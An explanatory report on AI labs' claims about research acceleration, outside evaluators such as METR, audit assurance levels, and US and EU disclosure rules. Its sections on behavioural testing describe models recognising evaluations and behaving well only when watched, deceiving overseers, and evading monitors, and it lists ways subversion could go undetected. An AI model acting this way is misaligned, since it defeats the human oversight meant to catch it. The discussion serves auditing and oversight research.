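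Research speed also affects safety, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, the company stated that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling".

This does not necessarily contradict Kwa's estimate. Research needs computing power as well as people, so doubling what each researcher achieves does not double the pace of progress. Kwa cited a rough formula in which the speed-up in progress equals the speed-up in labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, researchers who achieved 2.8 times as much would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would need to achieve about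 3.5 times as much.

Counting only "AI-attributable" progress makes an even bigger difference. If Anthropic had eight times as much computing power and its researchers achieved 3.5 times as much, its progress would be about five times as fast under this formula. Yet it would only just be reaching a threshold of two, because the extra computing power does not count. The threshold may suit a company that wants to measure its models' contribution, but a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare should care about the total speedup.

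Outsiders could not check the April claim because Anthropic had not published its method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by September the estimate had risen to at least 1.5, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That figure is a minimum, so it does not rule out a doubling. After examining internal data, METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and one of its researchers thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stood.

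### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI, by contrast, reported that its model GPT-6 Astra posed a hazard. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cyber capabilities, above High. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it restricted work on the model. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

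OpenAI again judged its own model, but a company's finding that its model is dangerous is usually more convincing than a finding that it is safe. Breaking into a well-defended system during a test proves that a model can do it, while a failure may mean that the test was badly designed or that the model needed better tools. OpenAI was also right to act before it was certain, unlike the officials at Davis-Besse, who wanted proof of a leak before they would close the reactor.

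OpenAI's figures show how the restrictions changed its use of computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. In the week after 7 August, computing power for models in Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that drop. These figures imply that Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

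So the rating affected Astra but hardly reduced this kind of training overall. That may be fine if the aim is to contain one dangerous model, since the others were presumably less capable, but the restriction was not a pause in the company's research. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, pointing out that when new rules restrict one use of computing power, researchers will find others.

### Two audiences for one number

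Investors will pay more for a company whose models are powerful and improving quickly, but a regulator may restrict it for the same reason. A frontier developer can therefore gain by overstating its capabilities to investors and understating its hazards to regulators. Research automation is both a capability and a hazard, so the developer has a reason to report more of it to investors than to regulators.

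Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. The eightfold increase in code appeared near the top of its June essay for a general audience, whereas its April system card emphasised how far the company was from a doubling. These figures measure different things and Anthropic attached caveats to the first, so this is not evidence of dishonesty. But the choice of measure can greatly affect how much progress a developer appears to have made, just as managers made overruns look smaller by picking the pair of cost estimates with the smallest overrun.

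In another example from the essay, Anthropic asked Claude what to do next at selected moments in research sessions, then had a second copy of Claude judge whether its suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in 129 moments chosen because the researcher was about to take a detour. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic explained in the main text how it had selected the first group, but put the second result in a footnote.

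A company's motives for what it reports are not always obvious. The Critical rating restricted how OpenAI could use Astra, so reporting it was partly against the company's interest, but calling a model too dangerous for general use also advertises its power. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of the research intern announcement, OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki warned that the risks of AI "are unfortunately going to grow from here". Anthropic has argued for the option of a coordinated slowdown, and evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens its case. An agency can't correct for these mixed motives by lowering every reported figure.

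People can interpret even accurate figures differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others who saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More consistent data would help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that companies could track, including tests of how well human oversight works and surveys of staff. If someone other than the company chose the metrics, the company would find it harder to publish only the flattering ones.

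### Anthropic's new baseline

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level.

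In its June essay, Anthropic argued against pausing alone because another company would take the lead, and everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a serious argument, especially if a competitor is close behind and less careful.

The newsletter Transformer covered Anthropic's removal of its old pledge under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). One objection to the removal is that the pledge would have mattered most when a competitor was close, because a company is then most tempted to continue without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic expected to break the pledge under pressure, removing it was more honest than keeping it. But in that case, governments that had relied on the pledge had less protection than they thought.

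The rewrite also makes Anthropic's record harder to interpret, much as rebaselining does for a late project. In a future report, Anthropic could truthfully state that it has followed its policy, even if the previous version would have required a pause. It could avoid this confusion by reporting, for each new model, whether the old rule would have required a pause.

The change makes the quality of the risk reports more important. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic's report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

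## Outside examination of AI developers' claims

METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey in detail because Anthropic had privately shown METR the questions. During 2026 METR went from reviewing Anthropic's documents to working in its offices, and OpenAI began to let outside assessors in too. METR has corrected part of what Anthropic told the public. But the companies choose their own examiners and can keep much of the evidence secret, so readers still have to accept many claims they can't check.

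### The February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of whether a model can work autonomously had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

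METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. The wording may also have influenced respondents, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

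Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But asking only the worried people to reconsider is likely to make the overall result more reassuring.

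One of the five participants never directly said that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met it. METR treated this miscount as a significant issue in the original version of its review, published in May. In an updated version published the same month, METR dropped this point and a minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

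The main criticism remained in both versions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the risk report: its own tests of the model, and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The criticism matters even though the conclusion is right, because Anthropic could use the same kind of survey for a more capable model, before months of public use could reveal a mistake.

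METR's example of a dangerous speedup short of full automation was AI running every experiment and analysing every result while people only chose the direction of research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next studied how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

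In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data and commenting on METR's work. METR thought the two probably knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, so their help was valuable. But it also meant that the company under examination supplied the evidence and helped interpret it. Ideally, an independent examiner could retrieve the records itself.

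#### The estimate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Nobody could have made this correction from public models alone, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access.

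The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reported that other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimated speedup depends on the old rate as well as the new one. If the index in the example had really been rising by 12 points a year, 19 points would be only 1.6 times as fast. Among the reasons its estimate might be too high, METR listed an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 and the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world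 effects were growing.

METR's overall judgement was less precise than its statistical estimates. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some disagreement remained within the team.

#### How much of the speedup came from AI

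METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. New hires or a run of good ideas could also speed up research. The 80 percent figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that progress has accelerated.

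The largest figures came from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. People using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight because people put little effort into answering, and because speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company equally.

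The second effect can be large. Under the rough formula that Kwa cited, researchers who achieved 12 times as much with the same computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 12 to the power of 0.55, or about four. That is still twice METR's estimate, although the two figures use different starting points. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their gains, as software developers did in METR's 2025 trial.

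Staff told METR that AI was mostly speeding up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, so it was not confident that it had found them all.

### What Anthropic removed

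METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

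Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded, in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and show others how to achieve it, making the risks worse.

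This is a reasonable argument, because a list of the techniques that had doubled one company's speed would be very useful to its competitors. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions protected the public rather than the business. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Trusting that judgement is harder because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence.

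However, a government official or a second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report from Anthropic. Congress would then be in a better position than South Carolina's utility commission, which set SCANA's rates without seeing Bechtel's report.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

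METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put the factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

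Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast by one of the company's leading indicators, Brinsa reported. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

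The public statement may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader told only that the factor was below two might have assumed a figure such as 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic itself had doubts. This is selective presentation, as was the Hanford contractor's optimistic summary, although Hanford's readers had access to the appendix.

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read the later assessment, went further and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

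Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In April Anthropic had described the test as a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's central estimate of 1.9 means progress was 90 percent faster than before. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, less than a doubling. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4.

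Researchers were already using AI during the earlier period. If AI was making progress 20 percent faster then, the speedup compared with having no AI would be 1.2 × 1.7, or slightly over two. The same evidence can therefore put Anthropic above or below a twofold speedup, depending on whether the baseline is no AI or the earlier period.

On 5 November McCandlish said that Anthropic's promised report on where it stood would appear in the coming weeks. The report would be most useful if it stated the period of comparison, the share of progress attributed to AI, and the range of uncertainty. But a company can act before these figures are settled, as OpenAI did with Astra, and an early warning threshold is of little use if a company waits for proof that it has crossed it.

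### The terms of access

METR conducted the May review under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not veto it or redact anything. By October, Anthropic had given up the veto for METR's new team of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with close to an employee's level of access.

| | METR's May review | METR's August–October assessment | METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's assessors, from November |
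|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | None | None, but free use of models | None | None for METR |
| Access | Private supplement and written answers | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Office, company computers and internal tools | Whatever each assessment needs, such as code, training data and model versions |
| Questions | Whether one section of a risk report held up | How fast research was accelerating, and why | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
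| Redaction | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance | For Apollo Research, confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto | METR could publish its main conclusions | No veto | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on using staff interviews |

Anthropic announced the embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. They can say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as long as they do not reveal what was removed. If Anthropic applies these terms as written, they are much better than those for the assessment that ended two weeks later.

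Anthropic offered some evaluators more freedom than others. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

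#### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and linked the agreements to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise because the assessors would not have employee-level access.

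METR had recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring. Under the new agreement, METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the model's developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. A narrower job is easier to do well, and a problem is presumably more likely to show up in the largest run than in an ordinary one. But METR could find nothing wrong there and still know little about the rest of OpenAI's work.

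Apollo Research will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

A more worrying restriction is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and misunderstandings. But if one of the Boeing employees who knew about the 2012 simulator test had mentioned it to an outside assessor under these terms, the assessor would have needed Boeing's confirmation or another source before publishing it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so a regulator would know where to start asking.

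### Too few examiners

Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explained that independence means having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for these examinations. It keeps the embedded team's work from METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

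METR still relies on AI companies, which have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. An organisation that studies frontier models would find it hard to do without either. A company that dislikes METR's findings could decline to invite it back, so METR has a weaker form of the problem that paid auditors have. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public suggests that this has not made it timid.

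Goodfire's independence is less clear. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The work may be very useful for safety, but a government should probably not count it as an independent check.

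Very few organisations can do this work, and METR is also examining both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

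Krell is right that six people will miss things. They can still do a lot if they choose their own samples, because employees will not know which records the six will read. The plants in Gujarat likewise did not know when a back-check would come. A more important difference between bank examiners and METR's team is that the examiners work for the government, whereas the team is at Anthropic by invitation.

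Governments could not simply assign AI examiners at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, because there are too few examiners. But a second organisation could repeat a small part of each examination using the same records. This would take far fewer people than repeating the whole examination, and would help show whether METR's conclusions depend on its own assumptions.

### Four levels of assurance

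*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second and third, they have deeper access to the company and rely less on its word. At the fourth, checking is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

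On this scale, METR's May review probably reached the first level at most. It covered one argument about one set of models, and METR relied on Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. The autumn assessment was closer to the second level, because METR saw extensive raw data and studied the company's research as a whole. But it lasted only 11 weeks, and Anthropic's staff assembled much of the data.

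METR's embedded team could reach the second level, and perhaps approach the third, if it stays for years and can follow up whatever it finds. The team is well short of the fourth, because a company that wanted to deceive six visitors could presumably keep a sensitive project off the systems they can see. OpenAI's arrangements look like the first level with some features of the second. Assessors will get source code and training records, but each will examine a limited topic, and Apollo has only four months.

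An audit that would give the same result whether or not the company was honest can't be evidence of its honesty. None of this implies that Anthropic or OpenAI is deceiving anyone. For an ordinary product, the first or second level may be enough. An agreement between rival countries to limit AI development would probably need the fourth, because each side would expect the other to cheat.

### What tests of behaviour cannot show

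An honest company could still be wrong about its model. Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that evaluators give the model tasks and watch what it does. This works well for proving that a model has a dangerous ability. It works much less well for proving that a model will never misuse one. The argument has three steps:

- The claim is about what the model will do in real situations, including those where it could cause harm without being caught.
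- A model that can tell tests from real situations could behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere.
- Such a model would get the same test results as a safe one, so the results cannot show which of the two it is.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model might learn during training to behave better when tested, without anyone intending it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic expects evaluators to recognise when a test has failed because a model is faking good behaviour.

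Models can recognise tests to some degree. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at it. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to cheat, though it doesn't mean the model will.

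#### More realistic tests

One reply is that a deceptive model would have to recognise nearly every test to pass them all. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. As with the sticking valve, a model that fails to recognise one test in a hundred would pass 300 in a row only 5 percent of the time, though a model that recognises every test would always pass.

So more tests and more realistic tests can provide real evidence against a model that is only fairly good at spotting them. But the calculation assumes each test has an independent chance of fooling the model. If all 300 contain the same giveaway, such as an implausibly tidy set of company files, they may provide little more evidence than one test.

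#### Evidence from outside the tests

Another reply is that evaluators do not have to rely on behavioural tests. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for example, will assess four claims that need different kinds of evidence. The last column gives one way each claim could be false without the assessors noticing.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the assessors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers | Training data and records | A reward for deception that nobody recognised |
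| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Behavioural tests | A model that recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring and records of real work | An attempt that the monitors did not flag |
| Assessors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | The model's reasoning and experiments on it | Planning that leaves no readable trace |

Combining the four kinds of evidence can greatly reduce the chance of missing a deceptive model. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of missing it, the chance that all four did would be less than 1 percent. But their failures are probably correlated, because a model that is good at hiding its intentions from a test may also be good at hiding them from a monitor. The first claim is especially valuable for this reason, since the model usually has less control over its training records than over its behaviour.

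Examining what happens inside a model, as Goodfire does, could eventually help more. It might reveal that a model is treating a situation as a test even when its answer gives no sign of this. But researchers still have to show that they are interpreting the model's internals correctly, and nobody has a complete list of what a dangerous intention would look like.

#### Testing the safeguards

A developer can also try to show that its safeguards would stop a model that set out to cause harm. This claim is easier to check because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions. People or other models can play the part of the harmful model and try to get past the monitors. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement to do another assessment of this kind.

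Testing monitors by trying to evade them replaces a question about motives with one about whether an attack succeeds, which anyone with access can observe. The attackers' skill still limits the evidence. If a new model is better at evading monitors than the people and models that tested them, the old result no longer applies, so evaluators have to repeat the test as models improve.

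## What AI developers must tell governments

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. The US federal government still relies on developers' promises, but since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to send the state some reports. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law, and the European Union has stricter rules.

### Four sets of rules

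The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of California's definitions word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

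The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this group. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers have to obey the act either way.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
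|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
| What they publish or file | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Same as New York, plus an audit report | Under the code, a safety framework and a risk report on each model |
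| Regular reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York | No separate report |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and, for incidents, also the attorney general | The European AI Office |
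| Inspection or audit | None in the act | None in the act | Annual independent audit | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

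The states mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer doesn't, so a voluntary policy becomes legally binding. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic therefore had to explain removing its pause pledge in February 2026, but it did not need permission.

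A framework can also be vague. California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors, so a developer that hardly ever uses them could apparently comply by saying so. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. The state's new office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it has a better chance of getting developers to be specific.

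The reports on internal use matter because developers use their own most capable models before releasing them, often to speed up research. However, a developer only has to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk it has made, so a developer that does little assessment has little to report.

### False statements and whistleblowers

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether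 they follow their frameworks.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that makes an absurd forecast it sincerely believes could therefore still break this law, though not the federal false-statements statute.

The word "misleading" could also cover selective presentation, though a state might struggle to prove it. To fine Anthropic for understating its acceleration in August, for example, California's attorney general would first have to show that the statement was about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, and not only about research speed. Anthropic could then reply that the statement was true and made in good faith.

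California and Illinois protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. New York's act has no such protection. California's SB 53 and the Illinois act both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, credits Illinois with going further than California by requiring one. SB 53 is in some ways more generous than the Illinois act. It lets courts award legal fees to employees who win, and once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

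The larger weakness is that both acts protect only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem is not covered, although the states' general whistleblower laws may help.

### Illinois's audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, would count as a financial interest. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. For security, the developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict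 their notes.

These terms deal fairly well with who chooses the evidence, but less well with who appoints the auditor. A developer could still look for a lenient firm, as the plants in Gujarat could before the experiment. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and list any conflicts of interest, but it has no back-checks.

The auditor has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, not whether its models are safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. But the section of the law that auditors must check also bans false statements, so an auditor who takes that ban seriously would have to compare the developer's public claims about risk with its internal records.

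State officials may not see the auditor's full report. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send the state a redacted copy. If officials ask for the report, the developer must give them access "with redactions". Another part of the act keeps secret any unredacted copies the state holds, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some, but the act does not clearly entitle officials to one. If the important pages are blacked out, Illinois officials could be as poorly informed as South Carolina's utility commission was.

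### What a $1 million fine can deter

A company profits on average from a false report when its gain is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, could gain $5 million by misstating the results of a safety test to release a model early.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, about 18 hours of this developer's revenue. Lying would be profitable even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, the loss would have to exceed $10 million to deter lying, so the state would need to prove at least 11 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each. New York and Illinois, which have higher fines for later violations, would need to prove five. In the EU, the maximum fine would be at least €15 million, so the expected loss at the same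 chance of detection would be at least €7.5 million, which would be enough to deter lying.

The difference grows with the company's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, while the American fines stay the same. The European Commission can also impose these fines on a developer that answers its requests with incorrect or misleading information, or refuses it access to a model.

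A developer caught lying would lose more than the fine. Investors might sue, customers might leave, and federal prosecutors might bring charges, as they did against SCANA's executives. For a company about to sell shares, these losses could be far larger than $1 million. The state laws help mainly by requiring dated statements that others can later use as evidence.

### Federal testing and the White House accord

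The federal government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's testers had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. But the agreements do not let the centre block a release, and a developer can decline to sign one.

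In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on promoting AI innovation and security, and OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework a day later. In the same week, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Congress was still at an impasse on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

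Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits":

- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
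- An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive the reports.

None of the four layers requires a developer to send the government anything. Even if an auditor found that a developer's monitoring had failed for months, the developer would comply with the accord as long as its board heard about the failure and the developer fixed it.

#### The case for flexibility

The libertarian Cato Institute praises the accord because companies can change their controls as models change and pick a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Audits may catch a faulty process before it harms anyone. If something goes wrong, the records would help a court decide whether the company was reckless or honestly missed the risk.

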